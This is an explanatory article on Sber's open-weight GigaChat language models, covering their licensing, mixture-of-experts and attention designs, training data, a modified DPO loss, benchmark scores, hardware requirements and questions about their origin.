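# Sber's open-weight GigaChat models: from GigaChat-20B-A3B to GigaChat 3 and its successors

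## Sber, GigaChat and what it means to publish a model's weights

Sber, the trading name of Sberbank, Russia's largest bank, develops GigaChat, a family of large language models and the chatbot that runs on them. Large language models learn from very large collections of text to continue and answer text. Since December 2024, Sber has put the weights of several GigaChat models online. Weights, or parameters, are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who has them can run the model on their own machines and modify it. The first of these models had 20 billion weights, and the largest, GigaChat 4, released in November 2026, has 708 billion.

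The Russian state controls the bank. The Finance Ministry holds the state's majority stake through the National Welfare Fund, a state reserve fund, according to The Moscow Times' *Sberbank Approves Record $10Bln Dividend Payout* (2025). In April 2023 the stake was 50% plus one share and carried 52.32% of the votes, according to TASS's *Sberbank CEO says share of Russia's non-residents among shareholders down*. An undated profile by UNEP FI, the finance initiative of the UN Environment Programme, puts Sber's share of Russian banking assets at about a third.

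The GigaChat team works at SaluteDevices, a Sber technology company formerly called SberDevices. *GigaChat Family* (2025), the main technical paper about the first open models, uses the new name, while the team's blog on Habr, a Russian site for programmers, kept the old one. The team publishes as ai-sage on Hugging Face, the site where developers share models.

GigaChat began in April 2023 as a closed test. Users had to join a private Telegram channel, Russian Search News reported. The SberDevices and Sber AI teams built the system with support from AIRI, a Russian AI institute. Herman Gref, the head of Sber, already called it "unique in its open architecture", though outsiders could not download it. Sber opened the chatbot to the public in September 2023. It also sold companies access through an API, which let their software send text to Sber's servers and receive answers. The stronger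 Pro and Max models of those years also stayed on the servers. MERA's *GigaChat Pro*, an entry on a public leaderboard for Russian-language models, labels the model "Closed" and "API".

Sber had already published Russian models, including ruGPT-3 and, in July 2023, the 13-billion-parameter ruGPT-3.5. By 2025 the GigaChat team rated even ruGPT-3.5 subpar on MERA's tests and presented the new family as a response to the shortage of open models pre-trained for Russian.

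### What a download contains

The first open GigaChat models had already served customers through the API, as the team notes in *GigaChat Family*. Publishing them meant putting a folder of files on Hugging Face. In the folder for the first dialogue model, ai-sage's *GigaChat-20B-A3B-instruct*, seventeen large files hold the weights, about 82 gigabytes in all. Everything else together takes up some 11 megabytes:

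- a configuration file of about one kilobyte, with settings such as the number of layers;
- two short Python programs that assemble the weights into a working model (their file names contain "deepseek", after the Chinese developer whose architecture they follow);
- the tokenizer, which cuts text into tokens, the words and word fragments that the model processes;
- the model card, a description of the model with instructions for running it.

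A user with these files and suitable hardware can run the model without an account or anything else from Sber. Sber does not see what users type into it, and cannot withdraw or alter a copy that someone has already downloaded.

The folder contains neither the training data nor the programs that prepared the data and ran the training. The team outlines the data in its paper, but in MERA's *GigaChat-20B-A3B* (2024), the leaderboard entry for the same model, the field for pre-training data contains only a dash. Later models also came without their training data. The card for ai-sage's *GigaChat 3.1 Ultra* describes a corpus in ten languages with about 5.5 trillion tokens of synthetic text (text generated by other models), but offers none of it for download.

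The downloaded weights also come without Sber's content filter. *GigaChat Family* describes a "censorship filter" in the API that guards against inappropriate content, but it runs on Sber's servers, outside the model. Someone who runs the weights themselves gets only whatever caution the model acquired in training and must build any further safeguards.

Sber's more recent releases also include training checkpoints, which are copies of the weights saved at intermediate points of training. Researchers can use them to study when an ability appears. ai-sage's *GigaChat 3.5*, a collection from July 2026, includes these checkpoints, and Antipov (2026) reports in *Сбер выпустил ИИ-монстра с 708 млрд параметров. Забрать его может любой* that Sber also released them for GigaChat 4.

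### Open weights and open source

Sber calls these models open source, and so does much of the press. "Open-weight" is the more exact term, because open source has a stricter meaning. The Open Source Initiative, the body that maintains the standard definition of open-source software, issued a definition for AI in autumn 2024. It requires that anyone may use, study, modify and share the system for any purpose, and that the developer supply what a person needs to do so:

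- information about the training data, detailed enough that a skilled person could build "a substantially equivalent system";
- the complete source code for training and running the system;
- the parameters, on terms that the initiative approves.

The definition lets a developer withhold training data that cannot lawfully be shared, provided the developer describes the data completely, including where it came from and how it was selected. For public data, the developer must list all the sources and where to obtain the data. The same conditions apply to weights, so "Open Source weights" must come with the data information and the code used to produce them.

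GigaChat meets the condition on parameters but only partly meets the one on code, because the published programs run the model but do not train it. The first models go some way towards meeting the condition on data. The team names Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and StarCoder2, a public collection of program code, as sources, and gives the size of each part of the corpus. But it identifies its books and academic articles only by category, and describes the additional code only as a "curated set". A skilled person could use this information to build a similar model, but hardly an equivalent one.

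The difference may hardly matter to a company that wants a Russian-language assistant on its own servers, since the weights are enough to run the model and to fine-tune it, or train it further on the company's own examples. It matters a lot to anyone who wants to check what the model was trained on, whether test questions leaked into its training data, or which texts Sber filtered out.

### What the MIT license permits and requires

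Sber has published nearly all of its open GigaChat models under the MIT license, a short license long used for software. Anyone may use, copy, modify, redistribute and sell these models, alone or inside another product, without paying a fee or registering. A company that improves a model may keep the improved version private. Copies must retain the copyright notice and the license text. The license excludes any warranty, so users bear the risk if a model fails.

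In a footnote to *GigaChat Family*, the team says the MIT license permits commercial and non-commercial use, re-hosting and fine-tuning "without restrictions". This is accurate, except that users must keep the license notice. However, in the ethical statement at the end of the paper, the team lists "restrictions" on the use of its research, including bans on censorship and spreading disinformation. The license contains no such terms, so it does not make these restrictions binding.

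The smaller version of GigaChat 4, with 37 billion parameters, is the exception to Sber's use of the MIT license. Sber released it under a noncommercial license for individuals, which limits it to personal research and hobby use, according to Faisal (2026) in *Russia's Sber Releases GigaChat 4*. Faisal adds that US sanctions on Sber limit who can use even the MIT-licensed models.

### How a mixture of experts works

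A name such as "20B-A3B" gives two sizes, 20 billion parameters in total and about 3 billion active. The two sizes differ because GigaChat models use a mixture-of-experts (MoE) design.

A language model is a stack of layers. In each layer, a step called attention first brings in information from earlier tokens, and a feed-forward network then processes the result. In an ordinary "dense" model, the whole feed-forward network runs for every token. An MoE layer replaces it with many smaller networks, called experts, and runs only a few of them for each token.

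The token reaches the layer as a list of numbers, *x*. A small component called the router multiplies *x* by its own learned weights and produces one score for each expert. The layer keeps the experts with the highest scores (in GigaChat 4, eight out of 256) and skips the rest. Each chosen expert processes *x*, and the layer adds up their outputs, giving more weight to experts with higher scores. Most designs of this kind, GigaChat's included, also have shared experts, which bypass the router and run for every token. The first GigaChat model has two of them beside 64 routed experts, and GigaChat 4 has one. In symbols, the output of the layer is

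$$y = \sum_{j\,\in\,\text{shared}} E_j(x) \; + \sum_{i\,\in\,\text{chosen}} g_i(x)\,E_i(x)$$

where *E* stands for an expert and *g* for the weight that follows from the router's score.

The router chooses experts separately for each token in each layer, so two neighboring words may pass through quite different experts. The router and the experts learn together, and any specialization emerges during training, without anyone assigning subjects to the experts. Shared experts can handle what every token needs, which leaves the routed experts free to specialize. In the GigaChat models, the experts specialized enough for the team to use them to keep the model's answers within a chosen domain, through a mechanism described in its code repository, *GigaChat*.

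For anyone who downloads the model, the design saves computation but not memory. The first open model has about 20.6 billion weights, judging by its file sizes, and uses about 3.3 billion of them, or 16%, for each token. Each active weight requires roughly one multiplication and one addition, so the model performs about 6.6 billion operations per token, compared with 41 billion for a dense model of the same total size. All 20.6 billion weights must still be in memory, because the next token may use experts that the last one didn't.

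How much memory that takes depends on the number format. The 82-gigabyte folder stores each weight in four bytes. BF16, a common format for running models, takes two bytes per weight, and FP8 takes one. ai-sage's *GigaChat-20B-A3B-instruct-GGUF* offers the same model at 41.2 gigabytes in BF16, 21.9 gigabytes in an 8-bit format and 11.7 gigabytes in a 4-bit one. The last two take slightly more than one byte and half a byte per weight because the files also store scaling factors. The BF16 copy is too big for a consumer graphics card with 24 gigabytes of memory. The 8-bit copy just fits, with little room left for the KV cache, the memory that a model keeps of earlier tokens while it writes. The 4-bit copy fits easily but loses some accuracy, since coarser formats round the weights.

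At the other end of the range, GigaChat 4 uses about 41 billion of its 708 billion weights per token, under 6%. In FP8, the weights alone need around 708 gigabytes. A server with eight 80-gigabyte Nvidia H100 accelerators has 640 gigabytes of accelerator memory, so the developers' example configuration, as Antipov reports it, uses two such servers. Few organizations own the hardware to run the model, although anyone may download it.

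### Base models, instruct models and how to compare them

Sber often publishes a model in two versions, base and instruct. The base model has only been pre-trained, which means it learned to predict the next token across trillions of tokens of text. Given a question, it may answer or continue with more questions. The instruct model is trained further on example dialogues and follows requests, so it is the version for ordinary use. Base models are mainly for developers to build on. Sber's own team turned the base version of a small GigaChat 3 model into ai-sage's *GFusion 10B A1.8B base*, an experimental model that fills in blocks of 32 tokens by repeated refinement instead of writing one token at a time.

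The developers further trained some of the instruct models with direct preference optimization (DPO). In DPO, developers collect pairs of answers to the same prompt, one better and one worse, and train the model to make the better answer more probable relative to the worse one, using an earlier copy of the model as the reference.

Sber's publications repeatedly refer to MERA, a Russian-language benchmark with a public leaderboard. Its overall score runs from 0 to 1. In the version current in December 2024, that score drew on fifteen tasks, including school-leaving exam questions, arithmetic, logic, quiz questions and programming. Eight more tasks, covering topics such as ethics and hate speech, did not count towards it. MERA is useful because it tests Russian directly, but it is not wholly independent of GigaChat. Alena Fenogenova, first author on the paper that introduced MERA, also supervised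 the research for *GigaChat Family* and worked on its evaluation.

### The releases

Sber released its open models in bursts, often around AI Journey, its annual November conference. Sber presented both versions of GigaChat 4 there on 26 November 2026, according to Vedomosti's *«Сбер» представил новые модели GigaChat и Kandinsky* (2026). The list of open-weight models omits GigaChat 2, the March 2025 generation, because Sber kept it proprietary.

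| Date | Model | Parameters (total / active, where stated) | License |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | GigaChat-20B-A3B, base and instruct | 20B / 3.3B | MIT |
| January 2025 | GigaChat-20B-A3B-instruct 1.5 | 20B / 3.3B | MIT |
| November 2025 | GigaChat 3 Ultra Preview | 702B / 36B | MIT |
| November 2025 | GigaChat 3 Lightning | 10B / 1.8B | MIT |
| March 2026 | GigaChat 3.1, in two sizes | 702B / 36B and 10B | MIT |
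| July 2026 | GigaChat 3.5 Ultra | 432B / 28B | MIT |
| July 2026 | GigaChat 3.1 Audio | 10B | MIT |
| September 2026 | GigaChat 3.5 Reasoning | 432B | MIT |
| November 2026 | GigaChat 3.5 Omni | 432B | MIT |
| November 2026 | GigaChat 4 | 708B / 41B | MIT |
| November 2026 | GigaChat 4 37B | 37B / 4B | Noncommercial |

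## GigaChat-20B-A3B, December 2024: the first open GigaChat

Sber published its first open GigaChat in three versions. The base and instruct models went online around 13 December 2024, judging by the file dates in ai-sage's *GigaChat-20B-A3B-instruct-bf16*, and the team entered the model on MERA's leaderboard on the 13th. GigaChat-20B-A3B-instruct 1.5, an instruct model with DPO added, followed in early 2025.

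That same week, on 11 December, T-Technologies (2024), the group behind Sber's rival T-Bank, released the 32-billion-parameter T-Pro and a new 7-billion-parameter version of its T-Lite, and called them the best open Russian-language models in the world. The GigaChat team could claim instead to have trained a model from scratch with Russian in mind. *GigaChat Family* provided the technical details half a year after the weights were released.

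### Architecture

The model has 28 layers. The first contains an ordinary dense feed-forward network, and each of the other 27 has 64 routed experts and two shared ones. During training, the team measured how evenly the router spread tokens over the experts and how confidently it chose among them. Some experts received hardly any tokens, while others received far more than their share. An expert that receives no tokens learns nothing, so its weights only take up memory. To counter this, the team tuned an extra term in the training objective that penalizes uneven use of the experts. It also made the first layer dense, because tokens were hardest to distribute there.

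The team says that in its experiments the MoE design trained twice as fast as "similarly sized" dense models such as Llama 3 8B, from the US company Meta, and answered with 40% lower latency. The paper contains no measurements to support the training claim. The base model's card, ai-sage's *GigaChat-20B-A3B-base*, has a speed table that supports the latency claim. GigaChat produced 137 tokens per second and Llama 3 8B produced 83, so GigaChat took 39% less time per token. Qwen2.5-3B, a dense model from the Chinese company Alibaba, produced 135. GigaChat therefore runs about as fast as a dense model with the same number of active parameters. Calling the models "similarly sized" is generous, because GigaChat has two and a half times as many weights as Llama 3 8B and needs correspondingly more memory.

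The team first trained the model on passages of 8,192 tokens, then extended its context (the amount of text it can take in at once) to 32,000 tokens and finally to 128,000. Models of this type mark a token's position by rotating the numbers that attention compares. A setting called the base controls the speed of rotation, and a larger base keeps distant positions distinguishable. The team raised the base from 10,000 to 300,000 and then to 1.4 million. The extension took about 1.8 trillion tokens and tens of thousands of training steps, although the team found in its own tests that a few thousand steps would have been enough.

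The team also studied what the experts had specialized in. It ran texts from the Pile, a public English-language collection, through the base model and counted how often each expert in each layer was active. Texts on sports, cooking, biology and programming formed separate clusters based on these counts alone. The team then identified the experts that were active at least three times as often as expected on a given subject and adjusted the router to favor them. Favoring the sports experts made the model write about sports. The team warns that such steering may also make the model worse at producing language in general.

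### A tokenizer for Russian

Tokenizers built mainly for English split Russian words into many small pieces, so Russian text takes more computation and fills the context sooner. The GigaChat team trained more than a hundred candidate tokenizers on different mixtures of Russian, English, other languages and code, and compared them by average characters per token.

On Russian Wikipedia text, the five GigaChat variants in the paper's comparison average 4.0 to 4.2 characters per token, compared with 3.4 for GPT-4o, 3.0 for Llama 3 and 2.7 for Qwen2. A Russian article of 10,000 characters is therefore about 2,400 or 2,500 tokens for GigaChat and 3,300 for Llama 3. GigaChat also generates each token faster, so it should write Russian more than twice as fast as Llama 3 8B. In English, GigaChat is slightly less efficient than Llama 3, with 4.3 to 4.5 characters per token against 4.6.

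### What the model learned from

The tokenizer suits Russian better than the training data would suggest. The team's repository, *GigaChat*, describes the base model as trained "specifically for the Russian language", but most of the web text is English. Web pages supplied 4.4 trillion of the roughly 5.3 trillion distinct tokens in the corpus, and *GigaChat Family* breaks them down by language:

| Language | Share of web text |
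|---|---|
| English | 63.76% |
| Russian | 26.49% |
| Portuguese | 7.80% |
| Arabic | 1.90% |
| Kazakh and Uzbek together | under 0.06% |

Russian web text therefore comes to about 1.2 trillion tokens, against 2.8 trillion in English. The team does not break down the books and articles by language, so the Russian share of the whole corpus is unknown. The phrase "specifically for Russian" fairly describes the tokenizer and the team's aim but is misleading about the data. The tokenizer also supports Kazakh and Uzbek, which are among the rarer languages the team wants to help, but the model was trained on at most 2.6 billion distinct tokens of web text in the two combined.

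The model read some material more than once:

| Source | Distinct tokens | Tokens seen in training | Average passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web pages | 4.4 trillion | 5.6 trillion | 1.3 |
| Books, articles and reference works | 630 billion | 1.3 trillion | 2.1 |
| Program code | 230 billion | 1.3 trillion | 5.7 |
| Synthetic text | 9 billion | 81 billion | 9 |

The synthetic part consists of mathematics and programming exercises. The team had a model solve each mathematics problem several times and kept the problems on which enough of the answers agreed.

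The team then trained the instruct model on about 250,000 items, including dialogues that professional annotators had written or rated. General knowledge made up 34% of the items, science 16%, calls to external functions 16%, and program code only 4%.

### An error in the training figures

The paper's account of the length of training cannot be right. It gives 9.5 trillion tokens in 8,000 steps, each step processing 2,048 sequences of 8,192 tokens. That is

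$$2{,}048 \times 8{,}192 = 16{,}777{,}216$$

tokens per step, so 9.5 trillion tokens need about 566,000 steps. Eight thousand steps would cover only 134 billion tokens. The learning rate alone took 2,000 steps to warm up, an implausibly large part of an 8,000-step run. The figure survived into the version of *GigaChat Family* in the 2025 proceedings of the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL).

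The token totals don't fully agree either. The tokens seen from each source add up to 8.3 trillion, while an appendix gives about 10 trillion for the complete training. Adding the 1.8 trillion tokens of the context extension to 8.3 trillion gives roughly that total, but the 9.5 trillion remains unexplained. For estimating the cost of the model or planning a similar one, 8 to 10 trillion tokens and about half a million steps are the safer figures.

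The team estimates that training the base model emitted 251 tonnes of carbon dioxide, as much as 157 passengers flying round trip between New York and London. The estimates for the instruct and instruct 1.5 models are 253 and 255 tonnes, so turning the base model into an assistant added very little.

### The modified DPO loss

Write *x* for the prompt, *y<sub>w</sub>* for the better answer in a DPO pair and *y<sub>l</sub>* for the worse one, π<sub>θ</sub> for the model in training and π<sub>ref</sub> for the reference copy. For each answer let

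$$r(y) = \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

This number is positive if the current model finds the answer more probable than the reference does, and negative if less. The standard DPO loss, which training tries to make small, is

$$-\log \sigma\big(\beta\, r(y_w) - \beta\, r(y_l)\big)$$

where σ is a function that turns any number into a value between 0 and 1, and β sets the strength of the effect.

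The GigaChat team found two faults in this loss. It rewards only the gap between the answers. If the better answer becomes half as probable and the worse one a tenth as probable, the loss falls because the gap has widened, even though the model is now less likely to give the better answer. The lost probability has gone to other answers, which may be worse than either. The team blames this for hallucinations (invented facts) and unstable training.

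The other fault arises when both answers begin with the same words, *p*. The contribution of this shared opening, *r*(*p*), appears in both *r*(*y<sub>w</sub>*) and *r*(*y<sub>l</sub>*), so it cancels when the loss subtracts one from the other. Standard DPO therefore does not train the model to keep a good opening probable.

The team's remedy was to give the two answers separate weights, β<sub>w</sub> and β<sub>l</sub>, and to add a term for the better answer alone:

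$$\text{loss} = \mathbb{E}\Big[-\log \sigma\big(\beta_w\, r(y_w) - \beta_l\, r(y_l)\big) - r(y_w)\Big]$$

𝔼 is the average over all pairs. The shared opening now contributes (β<sub>w</sub> − β<sub>l</sub>) *r*(*p*). If β<sub>w</sub> is larger than β<sub>l</sub>, making the opening more probable lowers the loss. The team does not publish the two values, but it writes that the weights prioritize improving good answers over suppressing bad ones, which implies that β<sub>w</sub> is larger. The last term also favors a more probable opening, because it lowers the loss whenever the better answer becomes more probable.

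The minus sign before that last term is a correction. *GigaChat Family* has a plus there, as does the ACL version. The plus is almost certainly a misprint, because the accompanying text describes the term as a "negative log-likelihood", which calls for a minus. With a plus and any β<sub>w</sub> below 1 (DPO commonly uses values around 0.1), training could reduce the loss without limit by making the good answer ever less likely.

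The new training helped most in open-ended conversation. According to ai-sage's *GigaChat-20B-A3B-instruct-v1.5 bf16*, the score on Arena Hard RU, which rates a model's answers to difficult Russian prompts, rose from 20.8 to 29.6. The score on a more general test of the same kind rose from 41.1 to 49.1, a gain of 8 points that the model card gives as 9. The other metrics stayed only roughly the same, though the card describes them as unchanged. In the paper's results, instruct 1.5 is about five points better than its predecessor at programming and seven points worse on MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems.

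### Scores

The team compared its open models with Qwen 2.5 7B, Llama 3.1 8B and T-Lite, which have 7 to 8 billion parameters. The scores run from 0 to 1.

| Test | Instruct | Instruct 1.5 | Qwen 2.5 7B | Llama 3.1 8B | T-Lite |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval (writing short programs) | 0.329 | 0.378 | 0.854 | 0.683 | 0.799 |
| IFEval (following precise instructions) | 0.411 | 0.433 | 0.819 | 0.812 | 0.730 |
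| GSM8K (school arithmetic problems) | 0.764 | 0.774 | 0.895 | 0.789 | 0.882 |
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 0.462 | 0.393 | 0.704 | 0.329 | 0.592 |
| MMLU (exam questions, English) | 0.648 | 0.650 | 0.710 | 0.682 | 0.718 |
| MMLU (exam questions, Russian) | 0.598 | 0.600 | 0.632 | 0.569 | 0.626 |
| RUBQ (Russian factual questions) | 0.675 | 0.688 | 0.373 | 0.484 | 0.583 |
| Winogrande (resolving ambiguous pronouns) | 0.750 | 0.762 | 0.636 | 0.624 | 0.670 |

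GigaChat was far behind in programming and following instructions, where Qwen scored about twice as high. It was clearly ahead on Russian factual questions. On RUBQ, instruct 1.5 even beat Sber's closed GigaChat 2 Pro, which scored 0.658. But Qwen and T-Lite both did better on the MMLU exam questions translated into Russian.

The team attributes the gaps in mathematics and programming to the small number of active parameters. This is probably part of the reason, since GigaChat uses less than half as many weights per token as its rivals, but it can hardly explain all of such a wide gap. The small share of code in the training dialogues may also have contributed. A company choosing a model in early 2025 had little reason to prefer GigaChat for programming or for tasks that require a strict output format.

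Sber presented the base model as slightly better than its nearest rivals. In the repository, it averages 49.11 points over twelve tests, ahead of Llama 3.1 8B with 48.40 and the older T-Lite 0.1 with 47.96, but well behind Google's Gemma 9B with 56.24. The lead over T-Lite seems to be due to an error. T-Lite's score on GPQA, a test of graduate-level science questions, appears as 0.25 in a table where all other scores are percentages. If it should be 25%, about what guessing would achieve, T-Lite's average rises to 50.02, above GigaChat's.

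The instruct model scored 0.513 overall on MERA. The repository compares this with 0.335 for T-Lite 0.1 and 0.392 for Gemma 2 9B. *GigaChat Family* later gave a fuller comparison, with 0.552 for the T-Lite that T-Technologies had released two days before GigaChat, 0.511 for instruct 1.5, 0.670 for the closed GigaChat 2 MAX and 0.852 for the human baseline. DPO made no difference to the total score.

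The first instruct model's MERA scores vary widely by task. On questions from Russia's school-leaving exam, it scored 0.325, more than twice the new T-Lite's 0.147 and level with Gemma 3 27B, a much larger dense model. But it solved only 4 to 6% of the problems in the leaderboard's programming task and about 4% of those in ruHumanEval, the Russian counterpart of HumanEval. It solved 33% of the problems in the English version. This large gap suggests that the test setup misread many of its answers, in which case the MERA total slightly understates its ability.

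### Honesty, helpfulness and harmlessness

MERA also includes ruHHH, a test in which a model must pick the more honest, helpful or harmless of two possible answers to a user. The test does not count towards the total score.

| Model | Honest | Helpful | Harmless |
|---|---|---|---|
| GigaChat-20B-A3B base | 0.574 | 0.593 | 0.552 |
| GigaChat-20B-A3B instruct | 0.689 | 0.780 | 0.759 |
| GigaChat-20B-A3B instruct 1.5 | 0.689 | 0.831 | 0.793 |
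| T-Lite 1.0 | 0.689 | 0.797 | 0.862 |
| GigaChat 2 MAX (closed) | 0.803 | 0.831 | 0.948 |
| Human baseline | 0.705 | 0.797 | 0.948 |

The base model did little better than guessing, which would give 0.5. The team concludes from the rise in the helpfulness score that DPO may help a model recognize helpful behavior, but the rise could easily be chance. The scores fit a test with 59 helpfulness questions, of which the instruct model got 46 right and instruct 1.5 got 49. The honesty score stayed the same, although hallucinations were one of the team's reasons for changing the loss.

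The team also writes that all GigaChat models come close to the best of their size on ruHHH. For harmlessness, this is true of the closed models but not the open ones. The first instruct model has the lowest harmlessness score in its group, and instruct 1.5 is still well below T-Lite. The test measures only whether a model can recognize the harmless answer, so a model may pick that answer and still write something harmful when a user asks.

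### Limitations the team acknowledges

The team lists several weaknesses. The models lack the advanced reasoning of systems such as DeepSeek R1, which work through a problem at length before answering. The team trained them to give long, attractive answers, which some users will find wordy. This may have helped instruct 1.5 in the arena tests, if the judges there also liked long answers. The models may have picked up stereotypes from their training data, which come from the Russian and English internet. The datasets for pre-training, fine-tuning and DPO are closed, so outsiders cannot reproduce the results for the proprietary models. They can repeat the tests on the smaller models, whose weights are open, but not the training.

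*GigaChat Family* contains no test of how the open models respond to harmful requests without the API's content filter. The team calls thorough evaluation crucial when a model is used on data outside its training domain, and whoever deploys the open versions is responsible for that evaluation.

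## GigaChat 3, November 2025, and the corrected version 3.1

Sber announced its next open models at the AI Journey conference on 19 November 2025. GigaChat 3 Ultra Preview has 702 billion parameters, 35 times as many as the first open GigaChat, and uses 36 billion of them for each token. GigaChat 3 Lightning has 10 billion and uses 1.8 billion. ai-sage's *GigaChat3* (2025) lists instruct versions of both models in FP8 and BF16, but a base version only of Lightning. Ultra was still in training when Sber released it, according to *Europe's largest open-source AI release*, a partnered article in Business Report. In March 2026 Sber released GigaChat 3.1, which comes in the same two sizes and was trained further.

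### How MLA shrinks the KV cache

The KV cache stores two lists of numbers for each earlier token in each layer, a key and a value, so the model doesn't have to recompute them. Attention compares each key with a query from the new token and, if they match well, adds the value to the new token's representation. Each layer has many attention heads that do this in parallel, and in ordinary attention each head has its own keys and values. For long documents, the cache can take up almost as much memory as the weights.

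Both GigaChat 3 models use multi-head latent attention (MLA), which DeepSeek introduced. The layer multiplies the token's numbers, *x*, by a learned matrix to get a much shorter list, *c*, from which two other learned matrices can rebuild the keys and values of all the heads:

$$c = W_{\text{down}}\,x, \qquad k = W_K\,c, \qquad v = W_V\,c$$

The cache holds only *c* and a short extra key that marks the token's position. The model need not even rebuild the keys, because

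$$q \cdot (W_K\,c) = (W_K^{\top} q) \cdot c$$

so it can transform the new query once and compare it with every stored *c* directly.

DeepSeek V3's settings, as listed in the machine-learning library EasyDeL, show how much memory this saves. With 128 heads and 128 numbers in each key and each value, ordinary attention would store 2 × 128 × 128 = 32,768 numbers per token in each layer. MLA stores 576 (512 for *c* and 64 for the position), about one fifty-seventh as many. Over 61 layers and 131,072 tokens, at two bytes per number, the cache shrinks from 524 gigabytes to 9. GigaChat 3 Ultra Preview accepts about as many tokens and should save about as much memory if Sber kept these dimensions.

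The compression doesn't seem to reduce quality. Raschka's *The Big LLM Architecture Comparison* cites DeepSeek's own experiments, in which MLA did slightly better than ordinary attention. Grouped-query attention, in which several heads share keys and values, did worse.

### How MTP speeds up generation

An ordinary model produces one token each time it runs. With multi-token prediction (MTP), the developers also train an extra part of the model to predict the token after that. On its next run, the main model checks this draft token and computes the one that follows it at the same time, so a correct draft yields two tokens from one run. The model discards a wrong draft, but checking it adds little time, because a lightly loaded GPU spends most of its time reading weights from memory, and two tokens can share much of that reading.

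Sber puts the gain at about 40%. The speed table in salute-developers' *GigaChat 3 Ultra & Lightning*, the team's code repository, bears this out for one request at a time:

| Model | Output tokens per second |
|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 357 |
| GigaChat 3 Lightning base, with MTP | 334 |
| GigaChat 3 Lightning base, without MTP | 234 |
| Qwen3-4B | 207 |
| YandexGPT 5 Lite 8B | 147 |
| Qwen3-8B | 140 |

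MTP increases speed by 42% here, so the main model must have accepted at least 42% of the drafts. It also accounts for most of Lightning's speed lead over Qwen3-4B, which is 61% with MTP and 13% without. However, Lightning with MTP takes 26 milliseconds to produce its first token, compared with 15 for Qwen3-4B.

The gain is much smaller on a busy server. Ai-sage's *GigaChat3.1-10B-A1.8B*, the model card for the newer Lightning, reports a test with 32 simultaneous requests on one Nvidia H100. MTP made the model 17% faster, switching from BF16 to FP8 made it 18% faster, and the two together made it 38% faster. Without either, Lightning was slower than YandexGPT 5 Lite, a dense model from the Russian company Yandex. With that many requests, the tokens together use most of the experts, so the GPU has to read most of the weights anyway and has less idle capacity for checking drafts. Someone running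 Lightning on a laptop can expect roughly Sber's 40% gain from MTP, but a company serving many users at once can expect less than half of that.

### The training data

The corpus covers at least ten languages, including Russian, English, Chinese, Arabic, Uzbek and Kazakh. The biggest change from the first model is the amount of synthetic text, which grew from 9 billion distinct tokens to about 5.5 trillion tokens, more than all the distinct tokens in the first model's corpus. Sber doesn't say whether the new figure counts repeated passes.

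Part of this text is questions and answers that models wrote from source documents. The team also had models add comments inside existing texts, and used "reverse-prompt chains", which presumably work backwards from a text to instructions that could have produced it. Millions of mathematics and competitive programming tasks included solutions, and the programming tasks also had automatically generated tests. salute-developers say synthetic data substantially improved quality, but publish no comparison with a model trained without it.

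### Did Sber train the models from scratch?

Sber says that it trained both models from scratch, "without relying on foreign base weights", and that DeepSeek V3 inspired Ultra's design. It evidently expected doubts, since the announcement of 3.1, as AI-Radar summarized it, stated that the models are not a DeepSeek fine-tune. The published settings allow a partial check. Those for the two GigaChat models appear in *GigaChat3-702B-A36B-preview* and *GigaChat3-10B-A1.8B*, two specification sheets from immers.cloud, a company that rents out servers.

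| | GigaChat 3 Ultra Preview | DeepSeek V3 | GigaChat 3 Lightning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layers | 64 | 61 | 26 |
| Routed experts per layer | 256 | 256 | 64 |
| Parameters in the files | 715B | 685B | 11B |

Fine-tuning changes the values of a model's weights but not its number of layers. Ultra has 64 layers, three more than DeepSeek V3, so Sber cannot have made it just by fine-tuning DeepSeek V3.

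The layers themselves are probably about as large as DeepSeek's. Each DeepSeek expert consists of three matrices of 7,168 by 2,048 numbers, so the 256 experts in a layer hold 11.3 billion weights. Three more such layers would bring DeepSeek V3 to about 719 billion, within 1% of Ultra's 715 billion. (The files contain 13 billion more weights than the advertised 702 billion, probably because they include the additional layer for MTP.)

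Given this similarity, the difference in layer counts does not rule out that one model was built from the other. A developer can copy an existing model's layers, duplicate a few of them and continue training, which produces a model with more layers than the original. Comparing the weights could rule this out, and anyone with enough storage can do so because both models are public.

Lightning also follows DeepSeek's design on a smaller scale. llama.cpp, a popular program for running models on personal computers, loads it with DeepSeek code. The program's *deepseek2.cpp* file puts Lightning in the same "lite" category as DeepSeek-V2-Lite, which has 27 layers. Before llama.cpp properly supported Lightning, a user tried to convert the model and described the result in *GigaChat3-10B-A1.8B GGUF [EXPERIMENTAL]*. The program required compressed queries, which Lightning does not use, so the user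 inserted matrices that change nothing. The model loaded, but it handled token positions wrongly and its answers got worse.

The repository and the model cards do not name the models that generated the 5.5 trillion tokens of synthetic data. If many of those tokens came from DeepSeek's or Alibaba's models, GigaChat learned from foreign models even though its own weights began as random numbers. The evidence is compatible with Sber's claim, which concerns the weights, but it does not establish that GigaChat was developed without foreign models.

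### What hardware the models need

Ultra's 702 billion weights take 702 gigabytes in FP8, at one byte per weight, and 1,404 gigabytes in BF16, at two. Willison noted in *deepseek-ai/DeepSeek-V3-Base* that DeepSeek V3's 685 billion parameters occupy 687.9 gigabytes on disk, which is consistent with the FP8 figure. A server with eight 80-gigabyte GPUs has 640 gigabytes of memory, 62 too few for the FP8 weights alone, without a KV cache. Two such servers have 1,280 gigabytes, enough for the FP8 weights but not the BF16 weights, and three have 1,920, enough for either.

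Sber's example command for Ultra uses 16 GPUs on two servers. One server is enough with newer GPUs such as the H200, which has 141 gigabytes of memory. immers.cloud offers the preview on six H200s for $28.39 an hour, or about $20,000 a month. For 3.1 Ultra, which accepts 262,144 tokens instead of 131,072, immers.cloud's *GigaChat3.1-702B-A36B* lists only servers with eight H200s, at $43.55 an hour.

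Lightning needs about 11 gigabytes of memory in FP8 and 22 in BF16, so it fits on a single GPU, including many consumer cards. It is the only one of the two models a small company or hobbyist could realistically run.

### The scores Sber published in November

Ultra Preview scored 0.683 on MERA, against 0.663 for the closed GigaChat 2 MAX. (*GigaChat Family* reported 0.670 for the older model, which would narrow the lead.) Ultra Preview also scored higher on every other test for which salute-developers gave both scores. It scored 0.866 against 0.781 on HumanEval+, a stricter version of HumanEval, and 0.784 against 0.716 on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems.

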